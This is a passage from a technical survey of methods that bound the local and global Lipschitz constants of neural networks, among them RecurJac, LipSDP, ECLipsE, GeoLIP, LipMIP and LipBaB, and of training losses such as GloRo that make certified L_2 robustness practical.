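RecurJac still uses intervals wherever a sign is unknown. Suppose the slope J of the output with respect to an undecided unit lies between -1.5 and 1.5. Multiplying J by the unit's own slope gives some value between min(J, 0) and max(J, 0). RecurJac replaces these limits with the constants -1.5 and 1.5, which no longer depend on J. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, use sloped lines instead:

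(J - 1.5)/2 ≤ J × (the unit's slope) ≤ (J + 1.5)/2.

The gap between the limits falls from 3 to 1.5. The lines also preserve the dependence on J, so contributions from different units can still cancel when the algorithm combines them. Shi et al. prove that no other straight lines give a tighter enclosure.

This method applies the idea behind Fast-Lin to both the network and the backward pass, which computes the gradient. It bounds the local Lipschitz constant for L_infinity perturbations and works with convolutional layers and other common architectures. If time allows, it also splits an undecided unit into on and off cases and bounds each separately. The larger bound holds for the whole ball.

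The table gives average L_infinity constants for the whole logit vector around 100 test images, without splitting. TinyImageNet is a set of small colour images in 200 classes.

| Network | Layer product | RecurJac | Shi and colleagues | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers, fully connected | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 | 5 s |
| MNIST, 4 layers, convolutional | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 | 8 s |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers, convolutional | 1,707,253 | 79,275 | 18,638 | 11 s |
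| CIFAR-10, 6 layers, convolutional | 365,293,440 | 12,502,332 | 1,049,448 | 30 s |
| TinyImageNet, 4 layers, convolutional | 1,512,185 | 24,032 | 4,557 | 95 s |
| TinyImageNet, 6 layers, convolutional | 87,148,664 | 714,189 | 25,096 | 137 s |

Splitting for up to a minute reduced the first constant from 688 to 397, but the second only from 5,473 to 5,459. On a tiny network where a solver could compute the exact constant, 12.13, the method gave 12.28 without splitting.

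The constants are up to about 3,500 times smaller than the layer product, but they are still too large to give useful certificates for ordinarily trained networks. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a vector constant of 18,638 certifies an L_infinity radius of 1/255 only when the margin is above 146. The six-layer CIFAR-10 network would need a margin above 8,200.

Bounds on individual entries can also prove that the output rises with a particular input throughout the region, which is true if the lower bound on that input's entry is positive. For a network that predicts income, Shi and colleagues proved in this way that the score for high income rises with weekly working hours for 98% of the people tested, compared with 95% for RecurJac.

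### Deleting inactive units

The methods so far bound the gradient one entry at a time, which suits L_infinity. For L_2, Huang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, still multiply the spectral norms of the weight matrices, but first delete the rows and columns that have no effect in the ball. For each unit that is off throughout the ball, these are its row in the matrix before it and its column in the matrix after it.

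The result can't exceed the ordinary layer product. Deleting a row from a weight matrix removes one entry from its output, which can't increase the output's Euclidean norm for any input. The spectral norm therefore can't increase either. The same holds for deleting columns, because a matrix and its transpose have the same spectral norm.

For a radius below 1, deleting two units from the example network leaves a first matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) and output weights (1, 1). Their norms are 1 and sqrt(2), so the product is sqrt(2), which is exact. In general, however, the method still assumes that the worst directions of consecutive layers align.

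The calculation uses only matrix multiplications, so it is fast enough to run during training, and the network can learn to tighten its bound. To help with this, Huang and colleagues clip each ReLU at a learned upper limit. A clipped unit is constant when its input stays below 0 or stays above the limit, so the method can delete it in either case. An extra term in the training objective rewards units that stay constant. After training, the method could delete more than 45% of the rows and columns.

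On CIFAR-10, at an L_2 radius of 36/255, training with the local bound raised certified robust accuracy from the 51.3% achieved with a global constant to 54.3%. Ordinary accuracy rose from 65.7% to 70.7%. With MaxMin, an activation that sorts pairs of values, certified accuracy was 60.7%, compared with 59.2% for the best earlier method included. The gain on TinyImageNet was smaller, from 22.4% to 23.4%. Most of the benefit comes from using the local bound during training, since applying it to a CIFAR-10 network already trained with the global one raised certified accuracy only from 51.3% to 51.8%.

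Local bounds are slow to compute because every input needs its own spectral norms. For one layer, power iteration took 137 rounds on average to converge. To save time, the group computes local bounds only for inputs that the global constant fails to certify and that an attack fails to break. For the network with 54.3% certified accuracy, the global constant certified 51.0% of the inputs and the attack ruled out 35.2%, so only 13.8% needed a local bound.

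Power iteration approaches the norm from below, so these certificates have the weakness described for layer products. As a result, a network trained with only two rounds of power iteration from random starting vectors reached 76.7% ordinary accuracy but only 0.5% certified accuracy. Storing each input's vectors and reusing them as the next starting point made two rounds enough for training.

### Choosing the size of the region

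As in Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem, a local constant certifies the radius

min(R, margin / K_p on the ball of radius R).

A larger R raises the first term but may increase the constant. Checking whether a given radius is safe takes a single calculation, with R set to that radius. To find the largest radius it can certify, an algorithm has to try several values of R, increasing R when the region limits the certified radius and decreasing it when the constant does. Weng and colleagues allow up to 15 steps in this search.

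The outcome depends on how the method treats units that become undecided. The table shows L_2 results for the example network at (2, 1), where the true distance is 1.414.

| R | Constant after deleting units | Certified radius | Constant from Fast-Lip | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.414 | 0.5 | 1.414 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.414 | 1 | 1.414 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 2.449 | 0.816 | 1.414 | 1.2 |
| 1.414 | 2.449 | 0.816 | 1.414 | 1.414 |
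| 2.5 | 2.828 | 0.707 | 1.414 | 1.414 |

Just beyond R = 1, relu(-x2) may switch on, so the deletion method must restore its row and column. The constant rises to sqrt(2) × sqrt(3) = 2.449, and the best certificate stays at 1. Fast-Lip also treats the unit as undecided, but it still bounds the slope in x2 between -1 and 1. Its constant doesn't change, and the search ends at the true distance.

Zhang and colleagues certify a larger radius by also using the constants for smaller balls. A straight path from the input stays inside the ball of radius t for its first t units of distance, so over that stretch the margin can't fall faster than that ball's constant. Adding up these limits along the path gives a smaller bound on the total fall than applying the largest constant throughout. With the deletion method, the example's margin can fall by at most 1.414 over the first unit of distance, which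 leaves 0.586. Beyond that it can fall by at most 2.449 per unit, so the certified radius is 1 + 0.586/2.449 = 1.239 instead of 1. For real networks, they divide the path into 30 steps and use the constant for the outer end of each step, which keeps the bound valid.

### Separating out the linear part

Two more recent methods describe each unit by the range of its slope on the region, which is more informative than on, off or undecided for smooth activations. Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks*, split each activation into a linear part, d times its input, and a remainder. The linear parts of neighbouring layers can be multiplied out exactly, so only the remainder needs a layer product. For one hidden layer with weight matrices W1 and W2 and slopes between 0 and 1, choosing d = 1/2 gives

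K ≤ (norm of W2 × norm of W1 + norm of W2 W1) / 2.

This bound is never worse than the layer product, because the norm of W2 W1 is at most the product of the two norms. In the example network, the weights for x1 and -x1 cancel, as do those for x2 and -x2, so W2 W1 is zero and the bound is half the layer product, or sqrt(2). It holds for all inputs, so the certificate is 1.414 and no region has to be chosen. The local version replaces the slope limits 0 and 1 with the smallest and largest slopes that each unit can have in the region. Sharifi and Fazlyab developed it for differentiable activations and arbitrary L_p norms, and its formulas don't require an optimisation solver.

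In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) compute local L_2 constants for fully connected networks using semidefinite programs, optimisation problems whose unknowns are matrices. They solve a sequence of small problems instead of one large problem for the whole network, passing a matrix from each layer to the next and narrowing the range of slopes along the way. Computation time grows linearly with depth, and a faster variant replaces the small problems with explicit formulas. They report speedups of several orders of magnitude over traditional semidefinite methods. As the region shrinks, their bounds approach the norm of the Jacobian at its centre, which no valid bound can go below.

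### Estimates from sampled gradients

CLEVER, a robustness score that Weng and several of the same colleagues proposed earlier, also uses a local constant but estimates it instead of bounding it. As *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) describes, CLEVER samples gradients at random points in the ball and uses extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, to estimate the maximum gradient norm there. The score is the margin divided by this estimate. The method needs only gradients, so it runs on large ImageNet networks.

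CLEVER scores can be much larger than certified radii. For the seven-layer CIFAR network, the average L_infinity score was 0.0112, about half the size of the perturbations that attacks found and 140 times the radius from Fast-Lip. On two small MNIST networks, where a solver could compute the exact distances, the scores averaged 0.043 and 0.039, while the exact distances averaged 0.078 and 0.068. Weng and colleagues conclude that CLEVER is a good estimate of robustness, but stress that it gives no certificate. Even when the average score is below the average true distance, the score for an individual image could still exceed that image's true distance.

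The main criticism, from Zhang and colleagues, is that sampling usually underestimates the Lipschitz constant, which makes the radius too large. They add that extreme value theory doesn't remove the problem, especially when there are many inputs.

A function of one variable shows how this happens. Suppose the margin is 1 at the centre of the interval from -1 to 1 and constant almost everywhere, but falls to -1 across a strip of width 0.001. The slope there is -2,000. A random point has a 1 in 2,000 chance of landing in the strip, so 1,000 samples miss it about 61% of the time. Every sampled slope is then 0, so there is nothing to extrapolate from and the whole interval appears safe. With thousands of inputs, a steep region can occupy a far smaller share of the ball.

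## Semidefinite and exact methods, and the hardness of the problem

The layer product treats one layer at a time, and Fast-Lip bounds one gradient entry at a time. Methods that treat the whole network at once can get much closer to the true Lipschitz constant, but they take much longer. Complexity theory explains why no method can be both fast and accurate on every network.

### What complexity theory rules out

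Scaman and Virmaux proved in 2018 that computing K_2 exactly is NP-hard for ReLU networks. But certification needs only a good upper bound, so it matters more how closely a fast algorithm can approximate the constant. Jordan and Dimakis proved that even approximation is hard for L_1 and L_infinity, assuming the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP. Under this assumption, for every constant c > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate K_1 or K_infinity to within a factor of order d^(1-c) on all ReLU networks with d inputs and one output.

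Their proof turns a graph into a network. An independent set is a set of vertices of which no two share an edge, and the size of the largest one is among the hardest quantities to approximate. The construction has three steps:

1. Create one input for each vertex and clip it to the range from -1 to 1, which takes two ReLUs.
2. For each vertex, add a unit in a second hidden layer that is on only if the vertex's own input is close to 1 and its neighbours' inputs are all close to -1. The units of two neighbours can never be on together, so the units that are on always mark an independent set.
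3. Divide each unit's output by one plus its vertex's number of neighbours, and add up the results. Every unit that is on then adds exactly 1 to the L_1 norm of the gradient.

K_infinity is therefore the size of the largest independent set. For three vertices in a row, that set is the two ends. When both their units are on, the gradient is (1/2, -1, 1/2), and its L_1 norm is 2. Adding an input that feeds every unit in the second hidden layer extends the proof to K_1.

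The conversion rules between norms give a weaker result for L_2. K_infinity lies between K_2 and sqrt(d) × K_2, so an algorithm that approximated K_2 to within a factor r would approximate K_infinity to within r × sqrt(d). The theorem therefore also rules out a factor of order d^(1/2-c) for K_2.

These hardness results concern the worst case. A fast method can still give a valid upper bound on every network and a tight one on many trained networks, but it cannot guarantee tightness on networks like the one built from a graph. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) notes that a local constant can be computed to any accuracy in polynomial time if the radius is small enough. In the simplest case, no unit switches inside the ball, and the constant is the norm of the gradient at its centre.

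### Allowing every activation pattern

The true constant depends on which activation patterns the inputs can produce. Most methods for global constants ignore this and let each unit be on or off independently. The largest gradient norm over all such combinations is an upper bound on the true constant. Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, call it the formal global Lipschitz constant.

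In the example network, let each of y1 to y4 be 1 if its unit is on and 0 if it is off. The gradient of the margin is (y1 - y2, y3 - y4). Inputs away from the creases produce only four of the 16 combinations of these values. The other 12 give gradients with at least one zero entry, so including them leaves the largest L_2 norm at sqrt(2). The formal constant therefore equals the true one, while the layer product is 2 sqrt(2).

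The formal constant is not always exact. For the earlier function max(x1, x2), built from relu(x1 - x2), relu(x2) and relu(-x2), the true K_2 is 1 and the layer product is 3.2. The formal constant is 2, but this value requires relu(x2) and relu(-x2) to be on together, which no input can achieve. The formal constant also ignores the biases, although these determine where the units switch.

Each additional unit doubles the number of combinations. Wang and colleagues checked all 65,536 combinations for a network with 16 hidden units in 4.8 seconds, but a network with 256 has about 10^77. Computing the formal constant is NP-hard in both L_2 and L_infinity, so practical methods need a further approximation.

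Scaman and Virmaux's method, SeqLip, handles one hidden layer at a time. It uses the singular value decomposition to divide each weight matrix between the ReLU layers on either side, looks for the worst on-off combination of ReLUs in each layer, and multiplies the results. For large layers the search is greedy and can miss the worst combination. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the result may then be smaller than the true constant, so SeqLip gives only an estimate and cannot support a certificate.

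### LipSDP

The same 2019 paper introduces LipSDP, which bounds K_2 without searching through the combinations. Take two inputs and let Δx be the difference between them. Let Δz_i be the resulting change in the sum entering hidden unit i, and Δa_i the change in that unit's output. The slope of a ReLU between any two points is at least 0 and at most 1, so Δa_i lies between 0 and Δz_i. This is the same as the quadratic inequality

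Δa_i × (Δz_i - Δa_i) ≥ 0.

Now take a network with one hidden layer, first weight matrix W1 and output matrix W2, so that Δz = W1 Δx and the output changes by Δf = W2 Δa. To prove that K_2 is at most sqrt(ρ), we look for weights t_i ≥ 0, one per hidden unit, such that

ρ |Δx|² - |Δf|² ≥ 2 × (sum over i of t_i × Δa_i × (Δz_i - Δa_i))

for all vectors Δx and Δa, including those that the network can never produce. For the changes it can produce, the right-hand side is at least 0, so |Δf|² is at most ρ |Δx|².

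Both sides are quadratic in Δx and Δa, so this is a condition on a matrix. With D for the diagonal matrix of the weights t_i and ᵀ for the transpose, the matrix with block rows

(-ρI, W1ᵀD) and (DW1, W2ᵀW2 - 2D)

must have no positive eigenvalue. Its entries are linear in ρ and the weights, which makes finding the smallest ρ a semidefinite program. Standard solvers can find its global minimum.

For the example network, ρ = 2 works with all four weights equal to 2. The left-hand side of the inequality minus the right-hand side is then

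2(Δx1 - Δa1 + Δa2)² + 2(Δx2 - Δa3 + Δa4)² + (Δa1 + Δa2 - Δa3 - Δa4)²,

which is never negative. This proves that K_2 ≤ sqrt(2), the exact value, and it certifies the full distance of 1.414 at (2, 1).

A deeper network has one such inequality for each hidden unit, and a single large matrix combines them all. LipSDP-Neuron chooses a separate weight for each unit, while LipSDP-Layer uses one weight per layer, which is faster but less accurate.

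For one hidden layer, Wang and colleagues prove that the LipSDP-Neuron bound is at most sqrt(pi/2), or about 1.25, times the formal constant. They add that guaranteeing a smaller factor is NP-hard for a closely related matrix problem, so the factor would be difficult to improve. It does not bound the gap between the formal constant and the true one.

Computation time is the main obstacle. In tests by Fazlyab and colleagues, increasing one hidden layer from 1,500 to 3,000 units made LipSDP-Neuron nine times slower. They split deep networks into short sub-networks, bound each one separately and multiply the results. This scales to many layers, but each split brings back some of the looseness of the layer product.

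### The error in the most precise variant

The 2019 paper also describes a third variant, LipSDP-Network, as the most accurate of the three. It adds a constraint for every pair of hidden units:

(Δa_i - Δa_j) × ((Δz_i - Δz_j) - (Δa_i - Δa_j)) ≥ 0.

This inequality is false. Suppose the sums entering both units rise by 1, while unit i stays on and unit j stays off. Then Δa_i = 1, Δa_j = 0 and Δz_i - Δz_j = 0, so the left-hand side is -1.

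For example, the one-variable function relu(x) - relu(x - 1) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The inputs to its two ReLUs always change by the same amount. The false inequality then forces their outputs to change equally too, which would make the function constant. LipSDP-Network therefore accepts any positive ρ, however small, and would certify an unlimited radius, while LipSDP-Neuron gives exactly 1.

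Wang and colleagues credit Pauli and colleagues (2022) with showing that LipSDP-Network does not produce an upper bound. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) notes that restricting the weights to a diagonal matrix, as LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer do, avoids the counterexamples. The 2019 paper still contains the faulty lemma, so anyone who implements LipSDP from it should leave out the pairwise terms.

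### Splitting the condition by layers

The large LipSDP matrix links each layer only to its neighbours. Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, use this structure to replace the large condition with one small condition per layer. Let W_i be the weight matrix that leads into hidden layer i, and D_i the diagonal matrix of that layer's weights. Starting from the identity matrix as M_0, the method computes

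M_i = D_i - (1/4) × D_i W_i M_(i-1)^(-1) W_iᵀ D_i

for each hidden layer in turn, choosing D_i so that all eigenvalues of M_i are positive. If M is the last of these matrices and W the output matrix, K_2 is at most the square root of the largest eigenvalue of W M^(-1) Wᵀ.

The split is exact, so any looseness in the bound comes from choosing the weights one layer at a time. When ECLipsE chooses D_i, it accounts for the next layer's matrix but not for later layers, so the bound can be larger than the optimum of the full problem. Each choice requires solving a semidefinite program only as large as one layer.

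A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, solves no semidefinite programs. It gives every unit in a layer the same weight, 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of W_i M_(i-1)^(-1) W_iᵀ. With this choice, each step multiplies the bound by at most the next matrix's spectral norm, so the result never exceeds the layer product. The table compares the L_2 bounds for the example network.

| Method | Bound on K_2 | Certified radius at (2, 1) |
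|---|---|---|
| Layer product | 2.828 | 0.707 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 2 | 1 |
| ECLipsE | 1.414 | 1.414 |
| LipSDP-Neuron | 1.414 | 1.414 |
| True value | 1.414 | 1.414 |

Xu and Sivaranjani report that their algorithms run up to several thousand times faster than earlier methods on deeper networks, with bounds very close to the earlier ones or better. The algorithms' running time grows linearly with depth. Solvers handle LipSDP's semidefinite programs in polynomial time, although the time grows fast enough with depth to make a single large program impractical. Xu and Sivaranjani therefore overstate the growth when they call it exponential in depth in their later paper on ECLipsE-Gen-Local. Other groups have exploited the zeros in the matrix, derived separate conditions for convolutional layers, or rewritten the problem so that ordinary deep learning software can optimise it.

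### Adding local information

LipSDP and ECLipsE assume that every unit's slope can be anything from 0 to 1, so their constants hold for all inputs. On a small ball most units have a narrower range. If the slope of a unit lies between α and β, the quadratic inequality becomes

(Δa_i - αΔz_i) × (βΔz_i - Δa_i) ≥ 0.

The inequality forces Δa_i to equal Δz_i for a unit that stays on, where α and β are both 1, and to equal 0 for a unit that stays off. ECLipsE-Gen-Local uses these narrower slope ranges, which the original ECLipsE could not do because its formulas require a lower limit of 0. The generalised condition also applies to any run of consecutive layers, so the method can bound how much the sums entering the next layer can change and narrow that layer's slope ranges before continuing. It can also bound the effect of selected inputs on selected outputs, which is useful if the outputs are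 different physical quantities.

For networks with one hidden layer, Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, fix one input at the centre of the ball and bound how far the output can move from its value there, which is all a certificate at that input needs. They can therefore work with the value of each unit instead of its change between two arbitrary inputs. If z is the sum entering a ReLU and a is its output, then a ≥ 0, a - z ≥ 0 and a × (a - z) = 0, and only the correct output satisfies all three conditions. Multiplying the non-negative quantities of different units gives many more valid inequalities. Even the pairwise inequality from LipSDP-Network is valid in this setting, because the same ReLU function computes both values.

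Their method includes a test that can show that the bound is exact. If the solution of the dual problem satisfies a rank condition, the bound is the true value, and the solution also yields the worst input in the ball. Otherwise, the bound is still valid but may be loose. The semidefinite program is too large for networks with hundreds of ReLUs, so the group first builds a smaller network that behaves identically near the chosen input. They demonstrate this on a classifier for handwritten digits.

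### Polynomial optimisation and GeoLIP for L_infinity

A bound on K_2 becomes a bound on K_infinity after multiplication by sqrt(d), which is 28 for MNIST images. Direct methods avoid this factor.

One of them treats the gradient as a polynomial. Each entry of the gradient is a sum over paths through the network, and each path contributes the product of its weights and the on-off values of its units. The L_1 norm of the gradient is the maximum of the sum of s_j × (entry j) over all s_j between -1 and 1, so bounding the formal constant means bounding a polynomial on a cube.

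LiPopt, by Latorre, Rolland and Cevher, does this with linear programs. To prove that a polynomial never exceeds λ, it writes λ minus the polynomial as a sum of products of terms such as y_i and 1 - y_i, with non-negative coefficients. These terms cannot be negative on the cube, so neither can the sum. Allowing products of higher degree tightens the bound but quickly enlarges the program, and the degree must be at least the number of layers. Wang and colleagues found degree 3 impractical even for a network with eight hidden units, for which the software estimated that computing one constant would take at least 200 hours.

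GeoLIP uses semidefinite programming to bound the formal constant. For one hidden layer, this constant is the maximum of a sum of products of two unknowns, each of which is 1 or -1 after rescaling. GeoLIP replaces each unknown with a unit vector and each product with a dot product. This enlarges the set of allowed values, so the resulting semidefinite program gives an upper bound. Grothendieck's inequality implies that this bound is less than 1.783 times the formal constant.

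This does not contradict the theorem of Jordan and Dimakis. GeoLIP's factor applies to networks with one hidden layer, whereas the graph construction needs two. The factor also measures the distance to the formal constant, not the true one. The difficulty also depends on the norm. For exponents strictly between 1 and 2, even the one-hidden-layer problem appears to be much harder to approximate. For L_1 it is easy, because we can maximise each entry of the gradient separately by switching on only the units whose contributions to that entry have the same sign.

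For deeper networks, GeoLIP solves a condition like LipSDP's, with additional weights that limit each entry of the perturbation to between -1 and 1. This version has no guaranteed factor. The table gives bounds on K_infinity for one logit of networks trained on MNIST. The lower bound in the last column is the largest gradient norm among 200,000 sampled inputs.

| Network | Layer product | LiPopt | GeoLIP | Lower bound |
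|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 16 hidden units | 579 | 259 | 185 | 175 |
| 2 layers, 256 hidden units | 2,697 | 1,012 | 425 | 307 |
| 8 layers, 64 units per hidden layer | 82,370,000 | too slow | 8,327 | 1,131 |

For the smallest network, checking every combination of units gave a formal constant of 175, which equals the lower bound. The true constant is therefore 175, and GeoLIP's bound is 6% too high. For the deepest network, GeoLIP's bound is about 9,900 times smaller than the layer product and at most 7.4 times too large.

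### Exact computation with LipMIP

LipMIP, by Jordan and Dimakis, computes K_1 or K_infinity exactly on a bounded region. It describes the network as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Every ReLU that can switch in the region gets a variable b that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. The program contains both the ordinary evaluation of the network and the backward calculation of its gradient. In the backward calculation each slope v passes through a unit only if the unit is on, so the program needs the product y = b × v. If v lies between l ≤ 0 and u ≥ 0, four linear inequalities express this product:

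l × b ≤ y ≤ u × b

v - u × (1 - b) ≤ y ≤ v - l × (1 - b)

The first line forces y to be 0 when b = 0, and the second forces y to equal v when b = 1. Evaluating the network ties every b to an actual input, so the solver searches only activation patterns that inputs in the region produce. LipMIP therefore finds the true constant rather than the formal one.

Stopping the solver early still gives a valid upper bound. Letting b take any value between 0 and 1 turns the problem into a linear program, LipLP, which is much faster to solve and also gives an upper bound.

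Jordan and Dimakis used the exact values to measure the errors of other methods on networks with three small hidden layers. Some of the networks distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, with an L_infinity ball of radius 0.1 as the region. The others had ten inputs and were trained on artificial data, and the region was the whole unit cube.

| Method | Result | Error, digits | Time, digits | Error, artificial data | Time, artificial data |
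|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sampled gradient | lower bound | -42% | 0.3 s | -33% | 0.3 s |
| CLEVER | estimate | -37% | 21 s | +28% | 1.8 s |
| LipMIP | exact | 0 | 69 s | 0 | 39 s |
| LipLP | upper bound | +39% | 0.2 s | +362% | 0.03 s |
| Fast-Lip | upper bound | +63% | 0.002 s | +388% | 0.001 s |
| LipSDP | upper bound | +114% | 21 s | +39% | 2.7 s |
| SeqLip | estimate | +120% | 0.02 s | +99% | 0.02 s |
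| Layer product | upper bound | +213% | under 0.001 s | +997% | under 0.001 s |

The best upper bound depends on the region. LipLP and Fast-Lip are more precise on a small ball, where many units cannot switch, but lose most of that precision on the whole cube. LipSDP gives the same constant for every region, so it is the tightest upper bound on the cube, even though it works in L_2 and this comparison uses another norm. CLEVER's average error on the digits would make a certified radius 59% too large.

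Computing exact Lipschitz constants can also expose wrong assumptions about training. In one experiment, penalising large weights, a common way to keep a network smooth, produced a larger Lipschitz constant than training without a penalty. Training on adversarial examples reduced the constant most.

### Exact computation in any norm with LipBaB

LipBaB, by Bhowmick and colleagues, covers all L_p norms and can compute both local and global constants. It uses branch and bound, which splits the region repeatedly and discards nothing that might contain the maximum:

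1. Find out which units are on, off or undecided in the region, and bound the gradient with intervals, much as Fast-Lip does.
2. Take the part of the region with the largest upper bound and choose an undecided unit in the earliest layer that has one. All earlier units are fixed, so the sum entering this unit is a linear function of the input, and a flat boundary separates the inputs that switch it on from those that switch it off.
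3. Split the part along this boundary and use a linear program to check that both halves contain inputs. Then fix any other units that the split has decided, and compute a new bound for each half.
4. Repeat until the part with the largest bound has no undecided units. The network is linear there, so the bound is the exact gradient norm, and no other part can exceed it.

For a global constant, every unit starts undecided. The method creates fewer than twice as many parts as there are linear pieces in the region, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of units.

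The largest bound is valid at every stage, so a user can stop at any time. On a network with ten inputs and three hidden layers of 30 units, the first L_2 bound was 139.8. After 19 seconds it was 30.7, guaranteed to be within a factor of 2 of the exact value. Computing the exact value, 19.5, took 79 seconds. Bhowmick and colleagues warn that the linear programming solver has a finite tolerance and may occasionally accept a pattern that no input produces. The reported constant can then be too large, but it is still a valid upper bound.

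*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* lists newer exact methods from 2024 and 2025, and these still take exponential time.

### Network sizes

The table lists the largest networks with reported times in these experiments. The machines and solvers differ, so the times indicate only the rough scale.

| Method | Norm | Region | Network | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipSDP-Neuron | L_2 | all inputs | 1 hidden layer of 3,000 units | 12 min |
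| LipSDP-Neuron, in 5-layer pieces | L_2 | all inputs | 500 hidden layers of 100 units | 12 min |
| LiPopt | L_infinity | all inputs | 1 hidden layer of 256 units | 45 min |
| GeoLIP | L_infinity | all inputs | 8 layers, 64 units per hidden layer | 5.5 min |
| LipMIP | L_1, L_infinity | bounded | 3 hidden layers, 70 units in total | 39 s |
| LipBaB | every L_p | bounded or all inputs | 3 hidden layers of 30 units | 79 s |

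Twelve minutes is reasonable for a global constant, which is computed only once, but local constants have to be computed for every input. At 69 seconds per input, LipMIP would take eight days to process the 10,000 test images of MNIST, even for a network with only 60 hidden units.

ECLipsE removes most of the computation that depth adds, but its matrices are still as large as the layers, and it applies to fully connected networks. Fazlyab and colleagues suggest writing each convolution as an ordinary matrix. That works for small images, but for large ones the matrix is too big to write out. For classifiers of large images, the layer product remains the practical way to bound the global Lipschitz constant, and its usefulness depends on how the network was trained.

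## Training networks so that the L_2 bound is useful

The layer product can handle very large classifiers, but it certifies almost nothing on networks trained in the usual way. A tighter bound would help only to a limited extent, because ordinary training often leaves the decision boundary close to the inputs. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that classified 85.7% of the test images correctly. Only 31.9% withstood a PGD attack of L_2 radius 36/255, so even a perfect verifier could not have certified more than that. When they made the Lipschitz bound part of the training objective, the layer product alone certified 58.4%.

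In easier settings, the bound is the main obstacle to certification. At radius 0.3 on MNIST, an ordinary network withstood the same attack on 96.9% of the images, but the layer product certified none of them.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, measured both effects on a small convolutional network for MNIST. An attack needed a median perturbation of 0.97, about 80 times the median certified radius of 0.012. They estimated that the layer product was 40 times too large. The remaining factor of 2 arose mainly because the margin did not fall at the maximum rate all the way to the boundary. Their training method raised the median certified radius to 1.02, more than the attack needed against the ordinary network. The gap between the certified radius and the perturbation the attack needed shrank from a factor of about 80 to 1.72.

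### Losses that include the bound

An ordinary loss falls as the margins grow, but it doesn't account for the Lipschitz constant. Training can therefore enlarge the margins by scaling up the weights, without increasing the certified radius.

In Lipschitz-margin training, the user chooses a target radius c, and the algorithm adds sqrt(2) × c × K_2 to every logit except the correct one before computing the loss. The correct logit remains the largest only if its original margin is large enough to certify the radius c. Suppose the correct logit is 3, the only other logit is 1 and K_2 is 1. Without the added term, softmax gives the correct class a probability of 88%. With c = 1, the other logit rises to 2.41 and the probability falls to 64%. With c = 2, it rises to 3.83, which exceeds the correct logit, so the loss is the same as for a misclassified image. Training can lower the loss by widening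 the margin or reducing K_2.

The algorithm updates its estimate of K_2 with one round of power iteration per training step, which takes about as much computation as adding one image to the batch. The target radius c should be chosen with care, because if it is extremely large, the best the network can do is to give the same output for every input.

Penalising large weights is simpler, but batch normalisation can scale the features back up after the penalty has shrunk the weights. Tsuzuku and colleagues account for this by including batch normalisation layers in K_2. On photographs of house numbers, their 16-layer residual network was 55.1% accurate under an attack of size 0.5, compared with at most 21.0% for networks trained with weight penalties. Its ordinary accuracy was about two percentage points lower, and its median certified radius was still only about 0.03.

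GloRo, the method of Leino and colleagues, adds an extra class that means "not certified". Let c now be the predicted class, e the required radius and K_(2,j) the constant for the margin over class j. In the tighter of the two versions, the extra class has the logit

the largest value, over all j other than c, of f_j(x) + K_(2,j) × e.

The predicted class's logit exceeds the extra class's logit exactly when each of its margins exceeds K_(2,j) × e, which is the condition for a certificate. The extra class is never the right answer for a training image, so any ordinary classification loss penalises the network for failing to certify. Lipschitz-margin training raises all competing logits by the same amount, including those of classes whose boundaries are far away, whereas GloRo leaves them unchanged and adds one new logit. On CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, published results for Lipschitz-margin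 training reach 38.1%, compared with 58.4% for GloRo, but the comparison is rough because the networks differ.

The table shows how this training changes the CIFAR-10 network. The values in the second and third rows come from a search for steep places, so they are lower bounds.

| L_2 constant for the margins | Ordinary training | GloRo |
|---|---|---|
| Layer product | 12,000,000 | 15.8 |
| Steepest slope found anywhere | 1,100 | 11.0 |
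| Steepest slope found near a test image, on average | 96.2 | 3.7 |

Only the ratios within a column matter, since the scale of the logits is arbitrary. The layer product is about 11,000 times the steepest slope found for the ordinary network, but only 1.4 times for the GloRo network, which has learned weights that make the simple bound nearly tight. On TinyImageNet, the ratio for GloRo is 2.1.

An epoch of GloRo training took 6.9 seconds, compared with 1.8 for ordinary training. Certifying the whole CIFAR-10 test set took 0.4 seconds. (Other researchers later found faults in the certifier's code, which belong with the effects of rounding.)

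Later losses distribute the margins more carefully. Brau and colleagues describe a loss called EMMA, which adapts the handicap to the closest competing class for each image. BRONet's loss, from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), gives less weight to images whose margins already exceed the target, so that the network can use its limited slope to increase the margins of the others.

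### Does a global constant limit certified accuracy?

Hein and Andriushchenko preferred local constants because a good classifier might be flat near the data and steep in between. Leino and colleagues prove that such a classifier always has an equally good replacement with a small global constant. Suppose a two-class classifier predicts the sign of f(x), and local constants certify the radius e at every point of a finite set S. Then some function g makes the same predictions on S, and its global constant certifies e at every one of those points. The proof constructs g:

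1. Two points of S with different predictions are more than 2e apart. Otherwise their midpoint would lie within e of both and would need both predictions.
2. Give every input the prediction of the nearest point in S. The boundary then runs halfway between points with different predictions, so every point of S is more than e away from it.
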